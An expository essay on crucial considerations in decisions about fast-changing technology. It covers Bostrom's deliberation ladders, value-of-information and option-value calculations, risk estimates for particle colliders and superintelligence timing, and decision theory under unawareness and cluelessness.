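# The neglect of crucial considerations in decisions about fast-changing technology

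## What a crucial consideration is and how decision-makers come to neglect one

A crucial consideration is an idea, argument or fact that would reverse or radically redirect a plan if the planners took it into account. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, explains the concept with a hiker in a forest who has a map, a compass and a heavy supply of water. The hiker mostly thinks about fine adjustments, such as how to read the needle more exactly and how much water to pour out to walk faster without running out. Then the hiker notices that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle may be pointing in any direction. All the earlier reasoning that depended on a precise reading is now useless, however careful it was.

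Bostrom gave the talk at an Oxford conference on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. He offered two informal definitions of a crucial consideration. The first is a consideration that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts if we took it into account. The second is an idea or argument that might reveal the need for "a major change of direction or priority" where we had expected a small correction. Because the second requires only that an argument might overturn the plan, an argument can qualify before anyone has checked whether it is sound. Almost any objection to a large project could meet this definition, so the stricter first one is better for judging past decisions.

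The third definition is more technical and assumes a fixed standard of value. Bostrom uses the example of a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce. Because nobody can aim at total well-being directly, the utilitarian pursues a high-level subgoal, such as faster economic growth. A crucial consideration is one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing that subgoal, where expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In the clearest case, pursuing the subgoal has a higher expected value than the best alternative before the consideration is known and a lower one afterwards. Bostrom sets no threshold for "radically", though *Superintelligence 29*, an online summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, gives this reversal as its example. He returns to the informal wording whenever the standard of value is itself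 in doubt, since a crucial consideration could overturn utilitarianism.

The idea of a crucial consideration predates the talk. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Crucial consideration* traces it to Bostrom's *Technological revolutions: Ethics and Policy in the Dark* (2007), a chapter in a book on nanotechnology. The chapter discusses how to judge a technological revolution in its early stages, when nobody can predict its long-term effects, which may include changes to culture and perhaps to human nature. Bostrom had sketched the background a year earlier in *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), where he proposed a thought experiment that applies today's methods of assessing technology to past revolutions. Farming, adopted some eleven thousand years ago, brought a population explosion and, at least at first, worse nutrition. The press Gutenberg used to print Bibles was later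 improved and used to print *Mein Kampf*. Bostrom expected the exercise to make assessors more modest and more alert to effects they tend to overlook, especially the further technologies that a first one makes possible.

In the 2007 chapter, Bostrom writes more pointedly that our best efforts to improve the world may be making it worse, because of some consideration that would change our minds "if we thought of it and were able to accord it its due weight". Decision-makers can therefore neglect a consideration by never thinking of it, or by thinking of it but being unable to give it the weight it deserves.

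People often find a crucial consideration in pieces. Bostrom uses the word "component" for an argument, idea or piece of data that settles nothing by itself but has a substantial chance of playing a central part in a crucial consideration once someone combines it with another piece. His remarks on insects illustrate this. The fact that insects are extremely numerous changes no policy by itself, and the suspicion that they can feel something may not either. Together they raise the possibility that the effects of human policy on insects outweigh its effects on people. Bostrom says only that the question is open and that the answer could matter a great deal.

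### The nanotechnology ladder

One crucial consideration can overturn another. Bostrom calls a series of them about the same goal, each reversing the conclusion of the one before, a deliberation ladder. His main example is whether to put more money into nanotechnology, here meaning the construction of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. He credits parts of the reasoning to *Engines of Creation*, the book in which the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the subject. Bostrom climbs seven rungs:

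1. Fund it. Nanotechnology could bring large benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Do not fund it. It could also yield new weapons of mass destruction, for armies or for terrorists.
3. Fund it. If the technology is possible, somebody will almost certainly develop it sooner or later. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it, and the danger grows.
4. Do not add funding. The responsible countries are already ahead. Extra money would only get them there sooner, with less time to prepare.
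5. Push as hard as possible. Hardly anyone is preparing, and hardly anyone will until a massive project is under way and people take the prospect seriously. A project that begins early begins from a lower technical base and takes longer to finish, so an early start buys more years of serious preparation.
6. Oppose extra funding. Superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or ubiquitous surveillance might remove the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do nothing about the dangers from them. The world will have to face all of these at some point, and it is better to face superintelligence first.
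7. Do not oppose it. Opposition would antagonise the researchers and make the opponents look anti-science, and a small group can barely move national funding anyway. It would do better to befriend the scientists and press for safeguards.

In Bostrom's example, a funder who stops reasoning after the third step would campaign for more money, but one who continues to the fourth would campaign against it. Further analysis narrows down the answer in most planning, but here it reverses the answer, and Bostrom sees no reason to think the seventh step is the last.

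Some rungs are weaker than others, and a sceptic could reject the argument at several of them. Rungs three and six both depend on what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture, which is the claim that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If a treaty could hold off a technology permanently, the argument would stop at rung two. Rung five is a claim about how institutions behave, which a historian could check. Rung seven concerns what a small group stands to lose by speaking up and has little to do with the merits of nanotechnology. A rung can also change the conclusion without being a sound argument. In Bostrom's other ladder, about whether to vote in a national election, one rung is plainly a joke, in which the voter decides that having climbed six rungs proves exceptional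 judgement and is therefore a reason to vote.

### Why reversals are commoner in large, unfamiliar questions

Few people face a ladder like this when they choose a job or a flat. Bostrom suggests several reasons why someone who wants ordinary things, such as a healthy family, a successful career and some relaxation, should run into fewer reversals than the utilitarian.

The most persuasive reason is feedback. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life, and the results came quickly enough for others to learn from them. Evolution has probably also fitted human wants to the opportunities humans can exploit. Utilitarian concern, by contrast, extends to billions of years and to civilisations unlike any that has existed, which nobody has experienced. A second reason is that the utilitarian goal itself may be hard to understand. If the universe might be infinite, it is unclear how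 to add up the well-being in it or how one person's act could change the total.

Bostrom's third reason is that humanity may be near a pivotal point in its history, close enough to see some of what will shape the future but too far away to see what to do about it. This affects the utilitarian much more than the ordinary person, who does not value a billion years of life a million times as highly as a hundred. Lastly, thinkers may have recently found some powerful new concepts and not yet exhausted them, so that discoveries are arriving in a burst.

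Bostrom offers these as possible explanations and does not count reversals in either domain. They also concern utilitarians, and few ministers or chief executives are utilitarians. The argument from feedback applies best to these decision-makers, because a government that licenses a new technology is usually doing so for the first time and may wait decades to learn the results. The puzzle about infinite universes hardly bears on any government decision. If the point about new concepts is right, the present rate of reversals would be temporary.

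Whether an act is good or bad can be obvious on one scale and unknown on another. Bostrom gives the example of a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list, which is a small, free improvement for the office. Its main consequence for the long-run future might be to speed up AI research very slightly, and Bostrom thinks that could make it harmful in expectation. He isn't advising secretaries against setting up mailing lists.

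### Risks, wrong estimates and bad luck

Effective Altruism Concepts' *The importance of crucial considerations* distinguishes ordinary considerations, which are information that can change our view of a course of action, from crucial ones, which are likely to change that view in a major way. In an invented example, a government expects a dam to bring benefits of 500 million and cost 300 million, a net gain of 200 million.

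Suppose a government plans a dam with an expected gain of 200 million. A 2 percent chance that a flood during construction will do 400 million of damage is an ordinary risk. It takes 8 million off the expected gain, the engineers allow for it, and the dam goes ahead. If concrete then costs 30 million more than planned, the estimate was wrong, but the dam is still worth building. Suppose instead that the rock under the site dissolves slowly in water, so that a full reservoir has a 60 percent chance of bringing the dam down, at a loss of 1,500 million. The expected loss from a collapse is 900 million, which turns the gain of 200 million into a loss of 700 million. No adjustment to the spillway would help, so the government should not build there.

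Bad luck also differs from neglecting a crucial consideration. If a dam stands on sound rock and the engineers correctly put the chance of an earthquake that would break it at one in ten thousand a year, the decision to build was right even if that earthquake strikes in the third year and the valley floods.

The boundaries of the concept are a matter of degree. An error in an estimate can be a crucial consideration if it is large enough. A cost overrun of 250 million, for example, would have stopped the dam as surely as the soluble rock. A consideration is crucial because of its effect on the decision, whatever kind of fact it is.

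A past decision counts as a case of neglect only if considering the factor would have changed the decision and the decision-makers could have known about the factor at the time.

The first question is whether the minister would have decided differently after giving the rock the weight that the evidence then supported, in view of what the dam was for. Asking only whether the minister would have stopped the dam on hearing about the rock is too weak a test, because ministers sometimes hear such things and carry on. The answer also depends on whose plan is being judged. A builder who knows about the rock and sells the dam anyway has overlooked nothing that affects his profit, but the ministry that buys it has made a mistake.

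A factor was knowable if somebody already knew it, or if an inquiry within the decision-makers' means would have revealed it before they committed. This test works well for facts, but it would count every missed argument as neglect, because in principle anyone can think of an argument at any time. A fairer standard for arguments is that someone had already made the argument, or that people in a neighbouring field routinely used the same reasoning. In either case, the evidence must date from before the decision. After a collapse, it is easy to find the one geologist who worried about the rock, but nobody looks for the twenty who worried about something else.

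We cannot answer either question by looking at the outcome. On the figures above, the dam on soluble rock has a 40 percent chance of standing, and even if it stands, the ministry has neglected a crucial consideration. Lists of famous disasters leave out every case in which decision-makers neglected a crucial consideration but no disaster followed.

### Four points of failure

Between a fact about the rock and a decision about the dam there are four points at which the consideration can be lost:

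- Discovery: nobody drills deep enough to reach the soluble layer.
- Transmission: a contractor's geologist finds it and reports it in an appendix that never leaves the contractor's office.
- Weighing: the minister reads the finding and treats it as one more item on a list of forty manageable risks.
- Action: the minister agrees that the reservoir must stay empty, but the order goes out after the valley has filled.

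Discovery succeeds when anyone has the consideration. Transmission succeeds when it reaches a person with the power to decide, in a form that person can understand. Weighing succeeds when that person accepts that it calls for a change of plan. The remaining step is to change the plan in time. The boundaries between stages matter because failures at different stages need different remedies. More drilling, for example, does not help a minister who already has the report. Some cases fall between stages. If one engineer knows that the rock is gypsum and another knows that gypsum dissolves, each has a component of the crucial consideration but neither has the whole. This is best classed as a failure of transmission, because both facts are already known and the engineers only need to talk to each other.

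An analogy that Bostrom draws with chess suggests one way in which weighing goes wrong. A chess player cannot calculate every line to the end of the game, so the player looks some moves ahead and then judges the position by a rough formula, with so much for pieces, so much for mobility, so much for the safety of the king. Policymakers do something similar when they score a plan as

c₁ × GDP + c₂ × employment + c₃ × equality + c₄ × environment

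and so on. Such a formula is a sensible economy. But a consideration that moves none of the listed terms has, in effect, a weight of zero, and officials can read it, understand it and still find that it makes no difference to the score.

### What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems that do AI research sharply speed up AI progress, and other research with it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the term to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also surpass them at designing machines, and so could build a better one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as an acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. MacAskill and Moorhouse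 (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider science and technology as a whole and expect decades of development to fit into years or months. No intelligence explosion has happened yet. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are still too small to start one, though newer systems are probably approaching the necessary level. The AI developer Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

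## What it is worth to search for missing considerations before acting

A planner who suspects that a crucial consideration is missing can look for it before committing to the plan. The search takes time and money, and it may turn up nothing. Whether it is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- q, the chance that a factor exists that would reverse the decision
- s, the chance that the search finds this factor if it exists
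- L, the loss that the planner avoids by dropping the plan
- c, the cost of the search, including the cost of the delay

Searching first changes the result only if the factor exists and the search finds it, which has a probability of q × s. The planner then drops the plan and avoids L. The planner pays c in every case. Compared with acting at once, the expected gain from searching first is therefore

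q × s × L − c

In economics, the value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if the decision-maker learns something before making it. Here it equals q × s × L. Effective Altruism Concepts describes research into crucial considerations as an attempt to maximise the value of information.

Suppose a plan is worth +100 if no reversing factor exists, −300 if one does, and nothing if the planner drops it. Let q be 0.2, s 0.5 and c 10.

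| What happens | Probability | Act at once | Search first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such factor exists | 0.8 | +100 | +90 |
| It exists and the search finds it | 0.1 | −300 | −10 |
| It exists and the search misses it | 0.1 | −300 | −310 |
| Expected value | | 20 | 40 |

Searching first doubles the value of the plan, even though it finds something only one time in ten. The formula gives the same difference, since 0.2 × 0.5 × 300 − 10 is 20. The planner doesn't need a precise value for q, which nobody has in a real decision. With the other numbers fixed, the search is worth doing whenever q is above one in fifteen, and it is often easier to judge whether a chance is above that threshold than to say what it is.

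In the example, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that the factor exists from one in five to one in nine. A second search of the same quality is still worth doing, because its information value would be about 17 and it would cost 10. If that also fails, the chance falls to one in seventeen and a third search would be worth less than 9, so the planner should go ahead without it. This calculation holds only if each search is a fresh attempt. If the same team drills the same holes again, s is close to zero.

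The formula holds only if the planner heeds what the search finds and would otherwise go ahead with the plan. Going ahead stops being sensible once q passes 0.25, because the plan then loses money on average. At q = 0.3, going ahead is worth −20, dropping the plan 0, and searching 15. Searching is still the best choice, but it beats dropping the plan, the best alternative, by 15 rather than the 35 that the formula gives.

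False alarms matter more. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the search produces a persuasive but mistaken objection to a sound plan. The planner then has a 0.08 probability of losing 100, and the gain from searching falls from 20 to 12. If the chance of a false alarm is one in four, the gain disappears. Planners could reduce this loss by following the advice in Bostrom's *Crucial considerations* talk. Someone who has just met a new argument with radical implications should change the expected value of their options by less than the argument seems to warrant, because such arguments keep turning up.

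### Irreversible plans and the value of waiting

Now suppose the planner can undo the plan once the trouble appears, so that the loss is 100 instead of 300. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, and searching first is worth 80 − 10 − 10 = 60. The search is as likely to succeed as before, but it no longer adds to the value of the plan, which it doubled when the loss was 300.

Reversibility is therefore a partial substitute for searching. A planner who would otherwise act without searching should pay up to 40 for a version of the plan that can be undone, and one who would otherwise search should pay up to 20. But reversibility only helps if somebody notices the trouble after the plan has started. Being able to drain a reservoir safely in a month is worth very little if nobody measures the seepage under the dam.

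Economists have worked out the general version of this argument for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached it independently. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

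Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version of the model. An owner can develop a piece of land now, or leave it alone and decide again in a second period, when the future benefits will be clear. Development is permanent. An owner who waits will get the better of the two uses in the second period, whichever that turns out to be. An owner who relies on today's averages gets only the use that looks better on average. If P and D are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, the difference is

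E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where E stands for the expected value. The difference is never negative, because picking the winner each time cannot do worse on average than picking the same side every time. This is the option value of waiting. It comes from the chance to use new information and does not depend on the owner being cautious.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that may hold valuable genetic information. An owner who keeps the forest for good gets 320 in total if it does and 60 if it doesn't. An owner who keeps it for now and clears it later gets 140 either way. If the two cases are equally likely, committing to keep the forest for good is worth 190 on average. Waiting to see is worth 230, because the owner keeps the forest in the good case and clears it in the bad one. If clearing it today would bring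 in 210, an analyst who compares only 210 with 190 would choose to clear it, and the owner would get 20 less on average than by waiting.

The size of the effect in real decisions is less clear. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary problems of valuation, such as how to count the benefits the forest provides to the rest of the world. Estimates of this kind are scarce. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also found that some of the theoretical results need changing when the owner can develop any fraction of the land, rather than only all or none of it.

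An irreversible act can still be the right choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected another economist on this point by showing that option value is never negative but the net benefit of preservation can be, in which case it is right to build immediately. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the equivalent rule for a firm, which should invest only when delay would cost more than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

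Waiting also has to produce information. If nobody studies the forest, the owner will know no more in the second period than in the first, so the option value is zero. A government that postpones a decision for a year without commissioning research incurs c, while s is close to zero.

Sometimes the planner can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill an exploratory well to find out whether a structure holds commercial quantities. The chance to learn this way strengthens the case for some development, though not necessarily for much. They thought such cases were not typical of environmental decisions. Biologists can find out whether a rainforest plant has medicinal uses by studying it, without anyone cutting down the forest.

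Economists disagree about how fast to adopt AI partly because they make different assumptions about how society learns of its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about the risks of a new technology over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, faster growth in the technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that regulators learn about harms from real use. Faster adoption then tends to be better because it reveals harms sooner, especially if regulators can reverse the adoption. Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Widespread use will show whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it is a dangerous way to find out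 whether a system can help someone make a pathogen.

A limited trial is the obvious compromise between acting now and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares a firm that deploys an AI system now with one that waits and one that runs a limited trial. The firm that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about using the system in its own organisation. The firm that runs a trial learns something about this at limited cost and leaves the large, irreversible spending for later. In the search formula, the trial raises s without exposing the firm to the whole of L.

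### When the delay does the irreversible harm

In the examples so far, the plan was irreversible and waiting only subtracted a fixed amount from the result. In many decisions, waiting does irreversible damage. If the delay in the first example subtracted 35 instead of 10, searching first would be worth 15, while acting at once would still be worth 20.

A government deciding whether to make power stations install scrubbers risks either spending money it cannot recover on pollution that turns out to be harmless, or letting pollution build up that it cannot quickly remove. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) considers a policy that costs $2 billion, which the government can adopt now or decide on in ten years. Each ton of pollutant does $20 of damage a year now, and in ten years the figure will be either $10 or $30 with equal probability. By a standard cost-benefit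 test, the policy is worth adopting now, with a net benefit of $0.5 billion, but waiting is better by $87 million. If the pollutant disappears at 1 percent a year instead of 2, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million.

Pindyck then widens the uncertainty, so that future damage is either nothing or $40 a ton, with the same average as before. Waiting becomes better by $506 million, even though the bad case is now worse, because a government that waits would still adopt the policy in the bad case and could save its money in the good one. With damage this uncertain, waiting remains the better choice even if the pollutant disappears slowly.

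In March 2021, several European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine against COVID-19 after reports of blood clots in recipients, a delay that could itself cause deaths. According to Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic*, the German authorities had seen seven cases of a severe clot in the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, more than they would expect by chance. Pugh and colleagues point out that people left unvaccinated during an investigation also run a risk, even though pausing seems careful. That risk depends on a person's chance of dying if infected and on how much the virus is circulating.

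Their figures for the risk of death once infected are about 0.3 percent for people aged 55 to 59 and 8.3 percent for those over 80. Suppose a week's delay exposes each person to a one in a thousand chance of an infection that the vaccine would have prevented. The delay would then kill about 3 people per million in the younger group and 83 per million in the older one. The German reports were of 4 to 5 clots per million, not all of them fatal. On these rough numbers, a pause is arguable for people in their fifties but indefensible for people in their eighties, unless another vaccine is ready for the older group.

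Most of the countries that had paused resumed after about a week, according to *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*. On 7 April the European regulator listed the unusual clots as a very rare side effect and judged that the benefits still outweighed the risks. Britain, which had not paused, announced the same day that it would offer people under 30 a different vaccine. The concern about clots was real and changed the plan for young people, but British officials made that change while vaccinations continued. A planner should ask whether an investigation requires a delay, because often the investigation and the action can go on together.

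The stakes are much larger in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if ageing no longer killed them. Under these assumptions, launching now rather than never increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. When he allows for a delay in which safety research reduces the danger, the best wait is usually a few years at most. It is longest when the research makes slow but real progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, people die during the wait while the launch becomes little safer.

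The 97 percent limit depends heavily on its assumptions. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years of life to only 60, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent. Bostrom also counts only living people and leaves future generations for other work. Extinction would prevent all of those generations, so including them makes L vastly larger and could justify a much longer wait. Even then, c still includes everyone who dies during the delay.

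The value of learning also depends on when in a project it happens. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers an AI developer with a fixed amount of extra time for safety research. Research done early protects more of the development that follows, but some of its results will not apply to later, more capable models. If half of the knowledge still applies after each step up in capability, a quarter still applies after two steps. Later models may also make the research more productive. Learning first is best if knowledge keeps its value and researchers learn at a constant rate, but it may not be if either condition fails.

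### When the argument for a small risk may be wrong

Planners often get q from experts. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why planners should not take a tiny figure at face value. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The chance that the experts made a mistake is much higher than one in a billion.

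Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the report's figure of one in a billion is P(X | A). The argument looks very solid, so they put the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. They think a catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument were flawed, so they put that conditional probability at one in a thousand too. Multiplying the two makes the second term one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report's argument is flawed.

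Even careful people probably make mistakes more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. Mistakes can also lie in the model or the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left a reaction out of their model. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

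The main test case is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into the same matter. Physicists argued that cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Their calculation had about thirty steps, so if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong.

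The argument did have a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that we would observe a surviving Earth even in a universe where most planets had been destroyed, because nobody would be left on the others to look. They corrected for this and got a risk below one in a trillion. Experts had missed a serious gap in an argument about the survival of the planet, but repairing it left the conclusion better supported than before, which shows that an unsound argument can have a true conclusion.

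This is why P(X | not A) is the weak point of the method. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent. They think it too bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist could reply that it is just as arbitrary to assume that the figure is higher, and no data will settle the matter. Still, the formula is useful for exposing absurd confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the risk from the collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, a number that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

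One objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that if there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another objection is that an unknown error could make the true risk lower as well as higher. That is correct for moderate risks, where the correction hardly matters, and it would make no practical difference to the q of 0.2 above. But when the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, while it could be higher by far more.

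The remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If it too has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both fail one time in a million, and the overall risk in the example falls to about 2 in a billion. But if both arguments rely on a theory that has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the risk cannot fall below one in 10 million, fifty times as high as with independent arguments, however many arguments the experts build on that theory.

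### Estimating what reviewers have not found

A planner who has asked several people for objections would like to know how many are still missing. There is a statistical method for a similar problem, and it comes from I. J. Good, the mathematician who first described an intelligence explosion. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, imagines a naturalist who catches animals at random and wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a new species. If the naturalist has caught N animals, and n₁ species have turned up exactly once, the chance is approximately

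n₁ / N

Good gives Alan Turing most of the credit, so statisticians call it the Good–Turing method.

Suppose ten reviewers, working independently, each list six considerations that bear on a proposed dam, for a total of 60 mentions. Some considerations, such as earthquakes, come up repeatedly, and 12 come up only once. The chance that the next mention will be new is about 12/60, or 0.2. This is because, if we remove one of the 60 mentions at random, the chance that the same consideration does not appear among the other 59 is exactly 12/60, and the next mention from a new reviewer should be about as likely to be new.

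The estimate is rough because there are so few mentions. Good suggests treating the variance of a count like n₁ as about equal to the count itself, so the 12 could easily have been 9 or 15, which would have made the estimate 0.15 or 0.25.

The q in the search formula is lower than 0.2, because most new considerations will be minor. If one new consideration in twenty would reverse the plan, the next mention has a 1 percent chance of doing so. With 300 at stake, that mention is worth about 3, and the planner should keep asking as long as another mention costs less than that. The one in twenty is a guess that the method does not improve. A consideration that hardly anyone thinks of also adds very little to the estimate, even if it would be fatal to the dam.

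The method assumes a random sample, which a panel of reviewers seldom is. If the reviewers are all hydraulic engineers, they will repeatedly mention the same things and leave few considerations that come up only once, so the estimate will be low because they are alike. Ten engineers who all work through the same checklist will produce no single mentions and an estimate of zero, however much they have missed. Sharing ideas also lowers the estimate. If the reviewers read each other's lists and repeat 6 of the 12 single mentions, the estimate falls from 12/60 (0.20) to 6/66 (0.09), though nobody has found anything new.

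The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer writes "gypsum" and another "soluble rock", a careless clerk will count one consideration as two. A planner can correct that by reading the lists. The lists will not reveal a blind spot that all the reviewers share, so the planner has to test for one by asking someone from a different field. Suppose a geologist joins the ten engineers and four of the geologist's six points are new. If the chance of a new point were really 0.2, and the points were independent, at least four of the six would be new less than one time in fifty.

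## Whether anyone can plan around considerations not yet thought of

A geologist can notice a problem that ten engineers all miss, because geologists already know that some rock dissolves. Other factors are unknown to everyone when the decision is made. To justify searching before acting, the planner must still assign a probability, q, that such a factor exists.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the difficulty in *Beyond Uncertainty* with a simplified episode from 1920s Australia. A conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and can either release a moth that may eat it or keep pulling it up by hand. She draws a table with one column for the moth eating the cactus and one for the moth leaving it alone, but none for the moth eating native plants and becoming a pest itself. The real moth did destroy the cactus, but other attempts in Australia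 to control pests with imported species ended badly.

The conservationist's problem is unawareness, which means not having thought of a possibility at all, as opposed to being unsure how likely it is. If she thought the moth had a 10 percent chance of becoming a pest, she could multiply that by the damage and include the result in her decision. Steele and Stefánsson also count absent-mindedness as unawareness, because the missing column affects the decision in the same way whether she forgot it or nobody had ever thought of it.

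### What to believe when a new possibility appears

In Bayesianism, the usual theory of rational belief, a person learns by starting with a complete list of possibilities, giving each a probability, and crossing out the ones that the evidence excludes. The theory has no step for adding new possibilities to the list.

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed one. Among their examples are the French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The bowls became breeding grounds for the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever, a link the doctors did not know about. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, a newly discovered possibility takes its probability from the old ones in proportion to their size. If A and B are old possibilities that exclude each other, then

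P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

where P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it. Suppose a planner gives a dam an 80 percent chance of paying for itself and a 20 percent chance of silting up first. Somebody then mentions that the rock might dissolve, and the planner gives that 50 percent. The old figures shrink to 40 and 10 percent, so paying off is still four times as likely as silting up. The rule does not determine the 50 percent, which is the number the planner most needs.

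The rule also fails in some ordinary cases. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are probably having an affair, not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. This makes friendship more likely relative to an affair, rather than just taking a little probability from each, because a party would explain the suspicious evidence. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that when awareness grows, "more or less anything goes", meaning that no general rule ties the new beliefs to the old ones.

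Crucial considerations often resemble the surprise party example. When a funder realises that nobody will prepare for nanotechnology until a big project starts, the realisation adds a possible outcome and also changes which of the known outcomes extra money makes more likely.

Philosophers still disagree about how to repair the theory. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) splits awareness growth into two stages, in which the list of possibilities changes and the person then assigns beliefs to the new list. Steele and Stefánsson had considered a different two-stage account, in which the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same in the first stage and change in the second, but rejected it as artificial. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate new possibilities if we treat them as finer divisions of existing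 ones. A planner who accepts that view still has to decide how much probability to reserve for possibilities not yet thought of.

### A column for "something else"

People who suspect that their decision table is incomplete can add a column for possibilities they haven't thought of. Steele and Stefánsson discuss solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet that even its supporters admit could have consequences scientists cannot yet foresee. A policymaker might favour it in every scenario she can describe but still reject it because she fears outcomes she hasn't thought of.

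Suppose the scheme is worth 100 on average across the scenarios she can name, which together have a 90 percent chance, and doing nothing is worth 0. She should reject the scheme only if she values it below −900 on average in the remaining 10 percent. She cannot say what would happen in those cases, but she can ask whether −900 is reasonable, given how unforeseen effects of large technologies have turned out before. Karni and Vierø (2014) developed a model in which people hold beliefs about how likely they are to discover unknown consequences, and attach a value to consequences they cannot describe.

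Steele and Stefánsson defend one firm constraint on such guesses, which they call Awareness Reflection. If you expect to become more aware but not to change in any other way, your present probability for anything should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later. They show that someone who breaks this rule will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. They make an exception for experiences that would distort judgement, such as taking mind-altering drugs.

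A planner who rates a plan at +100, but expects to rate it at +40 on average after learning more, should rate it at +40 now. Surprises can be good, so expecting them justifies a lower rating only if the planner has some reason to think they will tend to be bad.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness means having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than the alternative's. Greaves's *Cluelessness* starts with somebody who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay shifts other people's journeys by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the shift will almost certainly change which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, then depends on the decision to stop.

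The distant effects of swapping one person for another do not fade, and they will not cancel out exactly. If an act has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their total will on average be about 80 units from zero, which is probably more than the value of helping one old lady. Greaves accepts that we therefore never have much more than a 50 percent chance of being right about which act will turn out better.

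She answers that we can still compare expected values. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give the two stories equal probability, they cancel out, and we can compare the options by whether the old lady crosses safely.

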